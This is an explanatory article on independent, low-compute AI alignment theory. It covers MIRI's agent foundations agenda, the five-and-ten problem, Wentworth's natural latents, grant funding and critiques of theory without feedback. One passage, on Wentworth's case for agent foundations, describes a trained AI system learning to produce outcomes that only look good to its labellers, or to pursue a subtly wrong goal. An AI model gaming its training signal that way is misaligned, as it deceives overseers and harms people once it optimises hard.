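# Theory and conceptual work as a route into AI alignment for independent researchers without compute

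## Why alignment theory looked open to people without compute or an employer, 2013 to 2020

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Much of the research on it consists of experiments that need compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models, usually on rented or owned chips. A smaller part of the research needs almost no compute. It includes agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they reason, decide and hold goals. An agent here is anything that picks actions in pursuit of some end. It also includes a looser body of related conceptual work, which clarifies problems, definitions and arguments without running experiments on models.

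From about 2013, newcomers often heard that they could contribute to alignment theory as independent researchers, meaning self-employed people, usually on personal grants, who set their own agendas. That advice combines the claims that theory needs no compute, that people can do it about as well without an institution as with one, and that its results would help to align real AI systems. People tend to treat these as a single claim, but the first two can be true without the third. Composing chess problems, for example, needs neither a computer nor an employer, but it doesn't help to align AI systems.

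### MIRI's agenda

The advice developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which has since withdrawn from most of this research. MIRI held its first workshop on logic and self-reference in November 2012 and five more in 2013. In December 2014 it published the resulting research programme with six supporting papers (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). The main document is Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), which MIRI gave its current title in 2016 to distinguish the agenda from a newer one on machine learning.

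Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could start on immediately, that few others were studying, that were specifically relevant to alignment, and that nobody could safely delegate to an AI system.

Decision theory studies what makes an action the best one available. The obvious method is to work out what would happen after each possible action and choose the one with the best outcome. But a computer program that runs the same way every time will only ever take one of those actions, so the method requires working out what would follow from actions that cannot occur. No existing theory gave a satisfactory account of how to do this.

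Logical uncertainty is doubt about the consequences of things one already knows. Soares and Fallenstein picture a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. A reasoner may know the machine's full plans and still be unable to work out which chute the ball will come out of. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this doubt, because it assumes that a reasoner who knows the plans also knows everything that follows from them.

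The remaining topic is agents that are part of the world they reason about. The best mathematical account of ideal learning, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, puts the learner outside its environment, receiving data through a single channel. A real machine is part of its environment and runs on the same physics. Soares and Fallenstein could not define the learning problem for such a machine.

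The advice was right about compute, because a bigger computer would not solve any of these problems. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares wrote that nobody knew how to identify the best action for an agent inside its environment, even with full knowledge of the universe and unlimited computing power. He described the work as much closer to pure mathematics than to software engineering.

### The invitation to outsiders

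Soares wrote the guide for students and for professionals from other fields. It starts with textbooks on set theory, computability, logic and probability and goes on to reading lists for each topic. He gave two ways of joining MIRI's team. One was to attend a workshop and get to know the staff. The other was to make progress on the agenda alone and report it, and the fastest way to begin was to find an open problem on MIRI's research forum and solve it. (By 2022 the guide was sending newcomers to a career guide by the independent researcher John Wentworth instead.)

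MIRI also paid for local groups through a scheme called MIRIx, which reimbursed mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers for running their own workshops. A workshop needed only some friends, some MIRI papers, snacks and a whiteboard (MIRI, 2014). MIRI eventually listed fifteen groups, from Canberra to Zagreb, before it ended the scheme in 2024. It said openly that it wanted more people thinking about the problems and hoped to find researchers to invite and hire.

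Some outsiders started before the money was available. In April 2014, a month before MIRIx began, Scott Garrabrant announced a one-day workshop by members of a Los Angeles discussion group whose only affiliation with MIRI was having attended some of its events. By August 2016 he was on MIRI's staff. Outsiders had also shaped the agenda. Soares credits updateless decision theory, one of the agenda's central ideas, to Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev, among others. *Research Workshops*, MIRI's list of participants from 2012 to 2018, describes Dai as independent and Slepnev as a Google employee.

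According to the same list, two of the eleven people at the September 2013 workshop on decision theory were independent, as were two of the eleven at a May 2015 workshop on logical uncertainty. Most of the others came from universities such as Stanford and Berkeley, technology companies or MIRI. People could do this research without an institution, but most of these participants had one, and many had advanced training in mathematics from an institution.

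### What pen-and-paper work looks like

A good example is the five-and-ten problem, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses to show why choosing is hard for an agent inside its world. In the paper, Alexei plays a video game using buttons and a screen, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the environment she is trying to change, so her own choice is a fact about that environment.

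Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The "universe" is a short program that pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent is also a program, and it can read the source code of both. It spends a long time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5 I get *x*, and if I take $10 I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

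The search succeeds, even though taking $10 pays more. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if the agent takes $10 it gets $0."

1. Suppose that P has a proof. Then the agent, given enough time, finds a proof that $5 beats $10.
2. Its code now makes it take the $5.
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10. In standard logic an "if… then" statement whose "if" part is false counts as true, whatever comes after the "then". So the second half of P is true as well.
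5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. All of this follows from the source code, so the agent can prove it too.

So far the argument has only shown what would follow *if* P had a proof. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, removes the "if". It holds that whenever a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", the system can prove P itself. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that":

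□(□P → P) → □P

Step 5 satisfies the theorem's condition, so P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical error. It is true, in the empty sense of step 4, that taking $10 yields nothing, but only because the agent takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof". Thinking for longer does not help, since a long search guarantees the failure. The limited time real machines have for proofs does not remove the problem either, because Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, had already worked out a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources.

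Several repairs are easy to think of, but most of them fail. If the agent tries short proofs first and acts on whichever it finds, it takes the $10 in the simple case. But if the universe is rewritten so that it behaves identically and is harder to predict, the shortest proof is again a spurious one. Making the agent slightly unsure of its situation does not help, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can repeat the whole argument for the case in which it does. Forcing the agent to act at random now and then, so that it learns from experience what each action brings, works better. It goes wrong when somebody else can predict the agent, as when an employer who can read its source code is deciding whether to hire it as a security guard. A random, one-off theft might go unpunished, which would teach the agent that stealing is safe, even though the employer would not hire an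 agent with a policy of stealing.

The MIRI blog version of the argument says that intelligent machines probably won't get into serious trouble by deducing their own actions. The example matters there because people take the $10 without difficulty, but nobody can write down in general what they are doing when they weigh the action they will not take.

The exercise needs only one old theorem and two programs of a few lines each, which nobody has to run. Anyone who has taken a logic course can check the proof, and its validity doesn't depend on anyone's job title. But checking the proof doesn't establish whether the problem has much to do with aligning an actual AI system. Mathematics does not require its axioms to match anything in the world, as Alex Altair (2025) notes in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*. Alignment theory eventually has to match something in the world,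 so other arguments are needed to show that it is worth doing.

### The case for theory first

The main argument is that researchers without the right concepts cannot yet tell which experiments would help. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while a chess position does not dictate the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a branching tree of moves and replies. The full tree is far too large to build, but without the idea of it a programmer would struggle to explain why any practical shortcut deserved trust. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that in many fields the application came before the theory. They claimed only that certain theoretical insights have to come first where mistakes can kill people.

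The clearest later statement is Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). It starts from a deliberately crude plan in which people label outcomes good or bad, and developers train an AI system to produce the good ones. The system may learn to produce outcomes that merely look good to the labellers, or it may learn a goal that matches the labels in training but not elsewhere. Either way, the results look fine at first, and the damage comes when a powerful system optimises very hard for a slightly wrong target. This is Goodhart's law, which Wentworth illustrates with the story of a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and lumps of steel when they rewarded weight.

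Wentworth argues that not every measure fails in the end, though many people conclude otherwise. He relies mainly on an example in which engineers want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio. They design it to have zero correlation between the radio signal and the signals inside, but a clever eavesdropper still recovers information from subtler statistical patterns. If they had designed for zero mutual information, which covers every statistical dependence, the eavesdropper would have recovered nothing. Wentworth calls such a formulation a "True Name" and wants True Names for goals, optimisation, abstraction and the other components of agency.

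The example also shows how theory is supposed to help experimenters, by telling them what to measure. An engineer who tested the first device for correlation would have found none, and repeating the test on better equipment would only have made the false result more convincing.

This argument has holes, some of which Wentworth points out himself. People used secure codes and made good nails long before anyone had the mathematics, so alignment researchers might also stumble on something that works. He replies that people got codes and markets badly wrong many times, and that with powerful AI a failure may look like success until it is too late. He also judged that the post "mostly fails" to convey the intuitions behind the work. Mutual information is also a concept somebody had already found, so it shows that some things have True Names but is weak evidence that "human values" has one or that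 a person with a notebook will find it. Some people in the field doubt the premise too. Cole Wyeth, who works on agent foundations, suggests in *We are confused about agency* (2026) that people often use the title phrase to signal membership, and says he is unsure whether it is true.

### The first small grants

Independent researchers who needed no laboratory still needed money to live on. Much of it came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants, many of them to individuals working on AI risk, from 2017 until its managers announced its end in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). The fund could support any project likely to improve the long-term future. Its November 2019 round gave 15 recipients a total of $466,000, in grants of $10,000 to $62,000, for fiction writing and biosecurity as well as AI research.

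In that round Daniel Demski (not the Abram Demski of *Embedded Agency*) received $30,000, the same amount as Wentworth, for independent research on agent foundations. He planned to finish a paper on why a rational agent should act as if it had probabilities and utilities, the numbers that decision theory attaches to beliefs and preferences. He would start with an agent's preferences in each possible world, combine them across worlds, and use a known theorem to recover the probabilities. He hoped to show that the standard result needs fewer assumptions than textbooks state. Habryka (2019), the fund manager who wrote up the grant, based it on Demski's time at MIRI's summer programmes, where he had developed ideas several researchers liked, and on testimonials from people he had worked with there.

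A year later the Long-Term Future Fund gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000, more than a quarter of the money in its regular round, to develop a mathematical theory of general AI and its alignment using learning theory, the study of what a learner can infer from data. She had attended a MIRI workshop in 2015 while working at a company, was a contact for a MIRIx group, and had written dozens of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site. In the fund's *November 2020* (2020) report, Habryka called this the grant he was most excited about. He also admitted that he did not fully understand her agenda and had relied mainly on references from researchers at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, along with a few independent researchers.

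That was a reasonable way to judge work that few people could follow, but it meant that an applicant without an employer still needed to be well regarded by people who had one. Demski and Kosoy had each spent years getting to know those people.

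## John Wentworth's grants, career advice and research, 2019 to 2025

John Wentworth won the trust of the same circle in about a year. He left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried a few things, settled on alignment, and got his first grant from the LTFF in late 2019. He already had some experience when he quit, from posting on the discussion site LessWrong and working on problems about agency.

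That first grant gave Wentworth $30,000 to build a theory of abstraction for agents that are part of the world they reason about, using real-world systems for quick feedback. Habryka based the decision largely on how other researchers had reacted to Wentworth. Wentworth had attended MIRI's summer fellowship and proposed research directions that people there liked. Several alignment researchers vouched for him, and some of the field's leading figures were replying in detail to his posts on the AI Alignment Forum.

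### The later grants

In April 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Wentworth $35,000 to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different minds in the same environment come to use roughly the same concepts. According to the fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, four of the six fund managers gave the application the highest possible score, one scored it lower, and one didn't score it.

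Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher serving as a guest manager, explained the decision. He thought a better understanding of abstraction would help people work out what goes on inside AI models. He also thought the hypothesis mattered for strategy, because if trained models pick up human concepts anyway, some of them might be aligned more or less by default. He didn't expect Wentworth's research to change his own mind much on that question, but he would have supported the grant even if the project hadn't excited him. He wanted researchers with good past work to have "a sort of tenure" and feel free to follow ideas that others found unconvincing.

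A university usually grants tenure after years of publications and letters from outside experts. Wentworth had less than two years of grant-funded work, most of it posted on a forum. For outside support, Hubinger cited his own opinion and those of Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, counting all three as MIRI researchers. The argument for tenure makes sense when nobody can yet tell which ideas will work, but granting it then depends heavily on the judgement of whoever picks the first few researchers.

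The grants then became larger and less specific. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported that in late 2021 the fund recommended $50,000 for six months of general research by Wentworth, but had a private donor pay because a charity might not be able to fund such open-ended work. The fund also gave $45,000 to Aysajan Eziz, about whom it knew little, for a nine-month apprenticeship with Wentworth. In September 2022 Wentworth received $180,000 for a year's research on applications of natural abstraction, according to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). He reportedly received another $200,000 in 2023.

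By 2025 Wentworth had a different funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $258,000 from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn for research led by Wentworth, with a $200,000 advance awarded before the round ended. It also lists a separate recommendation of $230,000 for his collaborator David Lorell. Wentworth's own awards total about $750,000 over six years, including the 2023 grant. Soares, who had written MIRI's guide for newcomers, was one of the round's twelve evaluators.

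By early 2023, Wentworth's recommendation could also help other researchers get funding. When four researchers without an established track record applied to the LTFF, a fund manager wrote that strong references from Wentworth and one other researcher made him a lot more excited about the applicants.

### The 2021 guide

In 2021 Wentworth set out his advice in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He was 29, chose his own research problems and expected to make about $90,000 that year. A grant application took him about a day, and the answer usually came within about a month.

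Wentworth argued that alignment suits independent researchers because it is preparadigmatic: its researchers do not yet share methods, concepts or standards of success. If the existing approaches are probably inadequate, it helps to have people who are not committed to them. The drawback is that independent researchers must do a lot of explaining. He compared the field to optics before Newton, when, according to the historian Thomas Kuhn, every writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations.

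Wentworth's method starts with a question that the mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask chemists at Bell Labs, "What are the most important problems in your field?" Wentworth added a second, "How are you going to solve them?" He thought the most common mistake among newcomers was not knowing what the main obstacles to alignment were, or how their own work would remove any of them. He guessed that a large majority of people who could clearly answer both questions did get paid.

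The next step is to use knowledge that others in the field lack. Wentworth drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He advised people to write up a new idea even if it requires only knowledge of programming, some machine learning and the blogs everyone else reads, but not to be surprised if somebody has already thought of it.

The next step is publishing. Habryka had told Wentworth that successful applicants usually had a reference from someone trusted, public writing that showed they understood the problem, or an unusually clear application. Newcomers rarely have the reference, so Wentworth told them to write posts. He advised them to explain what led them to the idea as well as the idea itself, put examples first, and sketch experiments that might test a theory. He also advised them to message researchers directly for comments, because experienced people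 ignore most posts. The application is a small job after that, and Habryka wished people would write it like an email to him.

The guide is much less encouraging about who should try. Wentworth wrote it mainly for people who already had a broad technical background, probably at graduate level, though he had never been to graduate school himself. They had to want to set their own direction and have enough money to live on while they read, posted and waited. He guessed that someone with his 2018 background who knew where they were heading would need a few months, but he had taken about a year. When a reader with three years of savings asked how long to spend testing himself, Wentworth suggested 12 to 16 weeks.

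Wentworth's advice about money soon became outdated. In 2021 he wrote that the fund complained of having too few good projects. Excluding applications it rejected without a full review, the fund accepted 54% in late 2021 and 50% between January 2022 and April 2023. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reported that the same rate was 23.7% over the following eleven months. Good answers to Hamming's questions presumably still helped applicants, but they could no longer have helped as much.

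Steven Byrnes, another independent researcher, took a slower and safer path, which he described in a comment under the guide. In March 2019 he picked alignment as his next "intense long-term internet hobby", alongside a full-time job and children. He hoped at most to write helpful comments on other people's posts. His first original ideas turned out to be bad. He blogged about others for about a year, then looked for funding because he didn't want to move to another city to join an organisation. The LTFF rejected him and told him what his application lacked, but he had little time to fix it. People passed the application around, and a few months later another funder offered him a grant.

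Byrnes's story supports the advice to publish, but it contradicts the guide's suggestion that newcomers should aim for major contributions from the start. His application failed with one funder and the same application succeeded with another, which shows how much one fund's decision could depend on chance. Both men had some protection against failure, since Byrnes had a job and Wentworth had some means of support during a year without a grant. People without such protection took a bigger risk, and the guide contains no figures on how many of them succeeded.

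### Natural latents

Wentworth's research on abstraction is part of an alignment plan that he updates every year. He aims to understand abstraction well enough to read an AI system's internal concepts reliably, find one that would make a good goal, and point the system's own problem-solving at it. This requires the system to have a suitable concept, which is why he cares about the natural abstraction hypothesis.

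His standard example, which he repeats in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds, so an observer's detailed knowledge soon becomes useless. Only quantities that the collisions don't change, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box, still help to predict anything. This follows from the physics of the gas, so energy is as useful a concept for a superintelligence or an alien as for a person.

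A natural latent is a more general and precise version of what energy is in this example. Take a system with two parts, X₁ and X₂. A variable Λ (the Greek letter lambda) is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. For anyone who knows Λ, learning X₁ is no further help in predicting X₂.
- Redundancy: H(Λ|X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ|X₂) ≈ 0. Here H(Λ|X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains for someone who knows X₁. So either part alone is almost enough to work out Λ.

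Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads, Λ, is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.9. Somebody flips the coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. X₁ is the first list of results and X₂ is the second.

For someone who doesn't know the bias, 700 heads in the first batch makes about 700 in the second very likely. But someone who knows that the bias is 0.7 learns nothing about the second batch from the first, so mediation holds exactly.

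Redundancy very nearly holds. The share of heads in a batch has a standard deviation of at most 0.016, while the possible biases are 0.1 apart. Rounding the share to the nearest tenth therefore gives the wrong bias less than twice in a thousand times, even in the worst case, a fair coin. Nine equally likely biases give 3.17 bits of uncertainty, and a single batch cuts this to less than 0.03 bits. With only one flip per batch, mediation would still hold but redundancy would fail, because a single flip is weak evidence about the bias.

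Natural latents matter because of what they imply about other variables. Let M be any other variable that makes X₁ and X₂ independent. In the exact case, where the remaining uncertainties are zero, M always fixes the value of Λ. The proof is short:

1. Because H(Λ|X₁) = 0, Λ can be computed from X₁ alone. Call the result f(X₁). In the same way Λ can be computed from X₂ alone, as g(X₂).
2. X₁ and X₂ are independent given M. Anything computed from X₁ is then independent, given M, of anything computed from X₂. So f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent given M.
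3. But f(X₁) and g(X₂) are both equal to Λ, so Λ is independent of itself given M.
4. The probability that two independent events both happen is the product of their probabilities. So for every value λ that Λ might take, P(Λ = λ | M) = P(Λ = λ | M)². The only numbers equal to their own squares are 0 and 1.
5. Given M, then, one value of Λ has probability 1 and all the others have probability 0. In other words, Λ is constant once M is known.

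In the coin example, M could be the number of heads in the first batch. Given M, the batches are independent, because the order of the first 1,000 flips doesn't help predict the second batch. M also determines the bias almost perfectly, since one can divide M by 1,000 and round. M may contain a lot of other information, but if M is itself a natural latent, the proof also works with M and Λ swapped, so each determines the other.

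Let Λ be a human concept and M a variable inside an AI system. Suppose that the person and the system assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, that Λ is a natural latent, and that X₁ and X₂ are independent given M. Then the AI system has all the information needed to compute the human concept, however much its design differs from the human brain.

Even so, the theorem falls well short of proving the natural abstraction hypothesis. Some systems have no natural latent. For example, if two coins each land heads half the time and match nine times out of ten, nothing worth knowing can be worked out almost for certain from either coin alone, so no variable meets both conditions. The theorem also assumes that both minds divide the world into the same parts, and it doesn't show where in a neural network the information is or how hard it would be to extract. A system could also have an accurate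 concept of human welfare without pursuing it.

A further objection, from a reader of the 2025 update, is that concepts such as love and humour may come naturally to humans because of how human minds work, but much less naturally to an AI system. If so, the hypothesis could hold for gases and trees but fail for the concepts that matter most for alignment.

### Is the plan working?

With his first grant, Wentworth had promised a tight feedback loop, meaning that he would quickly find out whether an idea was right or useful and correct course. Four years later, in late 2023 and early 2024, he and Lorell tried to get one by building a product, an image editor that they worked on for three to four months. They took a standard image-generating network and tried to edit natural latents inside it, for example to move one person's head. If the theory was right, the edits would match the way people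 think about pictures. If it was wrong somewhere, users would show them where.

They chose the easiest and crudest option at every step, and the editor did not work very well. Because they had built it so hastily, they could hardly tell whether the theory or the prototype was at fault. Learning so little bothered them more than the editor's poor performance, and they came to see the whole project as a serious mistake.

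In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell estimated that they would have to become three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. Wentworth thought this was possible because working with Lorell seemed to have already made him about three times as productive, and a working source of feedback might have a similar effect. These figures are impressions. He also thought their results far exceeded what he would have expected in 2020 from two people.

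In 2022 Wentworth wrote that theory was ahead of his expectations and practice slightly behind, and warned that this pattern could mean the theory was losing touch with reality. When a reader reminded him of this at the end of 2024, he answered that getting from theory to practice had been about as hard as he expected.

By the end of 2025 the focus had moved back to theory. Wentworth called natural latents a "major foothold" and wrote that he and Lorell were looking for the next one, without knowing what it would look like. The theory helps identify which quantities matter in a system, such as the energy and volume of a gas, but not the laws that connect them or the form in which a mind would store them. Wentworth and Lorell knew even less about how a neural network represents the structure of its surroundings. That left many clearly stated problems to solve in a plan that needed to speed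 up.

Readers of the update disagreed about how much the work had achieved. One accused Wentworth of jumping from a few examples to the most general principles instead of working up to them gradually, a mistake Francis Bacon had found in Aristotle's followers. This reader thought the theory lumped together things as different as a particular solid object and the general concept of a tree, and called the result overly simplistic and "probably basically useless". Another agreed, and compared looking for the formula for good concepts to looking for the formula for a strong economy. Still, the first ranked Wentworth third among all writers on the philosophy of alignment, and the second thought he was very likely in the top ten for understanding of the subject.

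In the update, Wentworth argued that if abstractions are natural, they come from the world, so researchers can test the mathematics on any number of ordinary physical systems. That answers the complaint about too few cases, at least in principle, but it doesn't help with love or humour. A test on a gas is also an easy one, because physicists already knew which quantities mattered. A harder test is a system where people still have to find the right quantities by hand. Wentworth and Lorell spent several weeks of 2024 on one such system, the flow of fluids, hoping that the theory would eventually lead to a much better simulator, but they had nothing notable to report by the end of that year.

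## Objections about weak feedback and isolation, and the replies, 2016 to 2026

Critics raise two problems with the theory route, and the harder one is weak feedback. A theorem can be correct and have nothing to do with real AI systems, and proving more theorems won't reveal this. Wentworth and Lorell worked together with steady funding and plenty of readers, and they still struggled to find out whether their theory was any good. The other problem is isolation. Someone working alone has no supervisor, no colleagues and often no readers, so a mistake that somebody else would notice in five minutes can last for months.

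Working with other researchers relieves isolation, but it doesn't always improve feedback. Colleagues who can find a gap in a proof may still miss a false assumption about the world if they all share it.

### The 2016 review of MIRI's papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was considering a grant to MIRI and found its research hard to judge. It asked for MIRI's most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, and preferred work by newer staff because it wanted to know what further hires might achieve. MIRI sent five results, four about logical uncertainty and one about how a system can reason reliably about programs like itself.

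Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student supplied outside reviews. The fifth result, on logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and a staff member, Daniel Dewey, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda as a whole.

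Most reviewers found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. One paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, impressed its reviewer, and a draft by Kosoy got very mixed reviews. After discussing the results with its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers thought a supervised student would have got substantially further. MIRI's researchers had an office and colleagues, but they lacked experienced guidance because hardly anyone already knew how to do this kind of research.

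The advisers also generally didn't think solving MIRI's problems was crucial to reducing the risks of AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, produced transformative AI within 20 years. In 2026, that condition looks much more likely to be met than it did in 2016.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It made a grant at all partly because it didn't fully trust its own verdict. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic adviser. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time for discussion. If MIRI was right, even a careful outside review could not show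 whether the research was going well.

A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more, $3.75 million over three years. It explained in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) that the main reason was one very positive review of logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The method treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and adjusts them so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The reviewer was a highly regarded machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had never found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's work.

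The new review largely settled whether MIRI could produce good mathematics, which an expert can check, but did less to settle whether that mathematics would help with alignment. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical on balance after considering the advisers' arguments, but it now saw a more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

### MIRI's withdrawal

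In January 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Its new priority was to persuade the public and governments, hoping for an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development. At the end of the year MIRI wrote that its own and others' alignment research had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

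This verdict covered experiments as well as theory, so MIRI was not conceding that it should have run experiments instead. But it closed its agent foundations team while it kept supporting some alignment research, because its leaders didn't have enough hope for that team's work. Some readers thought this was strange, because a halt to AI development is useful for the time it gives people, and slow theoretical research was an obvious way to use that time.

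Abram Demski, one of the researchers whose opinion had helped Wentworth get his "tenure", was among those who lost their jobs. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), he wrote that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had no funding yet. Discussions about the team's future, then grant applications and job hunting, had taken up much of his research time that year.

Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) to raise money for several former MIRI researchers, but it raised relatively little. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design* lists one grant of $79,000 from Jaan Tallinn in 2025. The researchers mostly had to apply for money separately, as independent researchers do.

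Some of them found an employer in 2026. Clark (2026) reported in the June newsletter *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the alignment theory group Timaeus were starting a nonprofit, first called Sequent and then Resolution. Its new agent foundations team includes Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, as their colleague Jeremy Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*.

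### Can anyone test the theory?

In *Agent foundations* (2025), Altair explains why he doesn't run experiments. He reads mathematics, thinks, and tries to state and prove theorems, and he has never felt that he needed an experiment next. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and he thinks current AI models don't show the behaviour he wants to study. He also thinks researchers already have enough information about agents but haven't understood it. As a precedent, he cites the theory of computation, which Alan Turing developed in 1936 without needing experiments.

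A reader from outside AI safety replied to Altair's post that experiments are how people find out whether a consistent mathematical model describes anything real. The reader argued that people remember the pure mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't, so the theory of computation may be a lucky exception. The reader added that Altair could test his ideas on many things, including humans and cheap AI models that behave somewhat like agents. If a theory of agency doesn't apply to either, there is little reason to expect it to apply to the first powerful AI systems.

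Another reader defended theory by listing ideas reached largely by thinking, such as Einstein's account of simultaneity and Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase information. This reader added that most experiments lead nowhere too. The critic answered that these ideas succeeded because scientists later tested and corrected them and threw out their failed rivals.

The example of Turing supports Altair's case less than it seems to. Another comment said that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert, and that the work later turned out to be useful for computers. Altair had written that Turing wanted to build better computers, but said he wasn't very confident of that. If the comment is right, the example shows that theory can become useful without experiments, but not that people can aim theory at a practical goal and reach it, which agent foundations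 has to do.

Altair also replied that he had meant "experiments" narrowly, and that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. He said he would look for ways to apply his theory once it made strong claims. After more than three years he didn't have such a theory, and he would not be surprised to need a few more years. That is a reasonable position for a researcher, but a funder may be unable to tell for years whether such a project will ever produce a testable theory.

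Another critic compared the field to string theory and asked for predictions about current or near-future AI systems. One researcher had already made one using Solomonoff's theory of ideal learning, which favours explanations that fit into a short computer program. The researcher had predicted that language models would be fairly good at continuing sequences generated on this principle, even without special training, and apparently they are. Training on similar sequences also seems to make models better at predicting ordinary text. The researcher called the evidence "very loose", but this is the kind of prediction the critic had asked for. However, it concerns how models learn to predict, while alignment depends more on how they form goals and make decisions.

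Wentworth had turned the objection against experimenters in December 2024, in *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem*. He argued that quick feedback draws researchers to tractable problems that may not matter, like the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. The organisers of AFFINE, which was running a seminar on alignment theory by 2026, also blame money and status. Most training programmes expect results within months, and the only dependable way to get them in an unsettled field is to adopt somebody's framework before anyone knows whether it is right.

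This is a good argument against ranking research by how quickly it produces results, since an experiment can give a clear answer to a question that didn't matter. But it is an incomplete defence of theory, because it doesn't give theorists a way to find out when they are working on the wrong thing. Wentworth evidently thought he needed a way to find out, since he spent months on the image editor.

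Some newer organisations accept both points and try to combine theory with experiments. Resolution expects theory to show which experiments are worth running, and experiments to expose wrong theories. Its founders say a proof is worth a thousand experiments, but also that their proofs will be about toy versions of the problem, so further tests could always add confidence. AIXI Labs, which Cole Wyeth and others announced in July 2026, studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent built on Solomonoff's theory. It plans to turn its safety ideas into working software, although its founders warn that feedback loops and visible progress can be "seductive incentives".

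One reader of the AIXI Labs announcement doubted that AIXI resembles the systems that companies build. An AIXI agent maximises its reward, whereas developers use reward as a signal of the behaviour they want, and they have settled on training methods that make the signal fairly effective. A theory of pure reward maximisers may therefore not apply to those systems. This objection is useful feedback whether or not it is correct, and it required no experiment. A good critic can spot a mismatch between a model and the world long before a test is possible, but has to read the work to do so.

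### Working alone

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) knew about this problem while they were funding people to work alone. In the fund's May 2021 report, Adam Gleave wrote that he applied "a fairly high bar" to long-term independent research, because it is hard to be productive in isolation. He was explaining a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi, who wanted a year to move from the theory of distributed computing to alignment. Shimi had a PhD, so he needed less supervision than most, and Evan Hubinger was informally mentoring him for about an hour a week. Shimi wanted a job at an organisation but had struggled to find one during the pandemic, and Gleave treated the grant more as support between jobs than as the start of an independent career.

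Daniel Eth, a guest manager, had similar doubts about an $80,401 grant to Tegan McCaslin, her third from the fund. McCaslin worked on AI forecasting and had compared the brains of birds and primates, and the efficiency of evolution with that of deep learning. Eth thought the greatest danger for long-term independent researchers was drifting away from what the field needs. He also worried about the lack of feedback on their projects and skills, and about good work failing to reach readers because no organisation circulates it. He thought McCaslin had avoided drifting, but that her research had received less attention than it deserved.

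Eth's remedy was to publish more unfinished work, which lets other people comment and reminds them that the researcher exists. Wentworth similarly advised writing posts and asking for comments. Eth meant his warnings for other independent researchers too, and they probably apply even more strongly to alignment theory than to forecasting, where a researcher can at least wait and see what happens.

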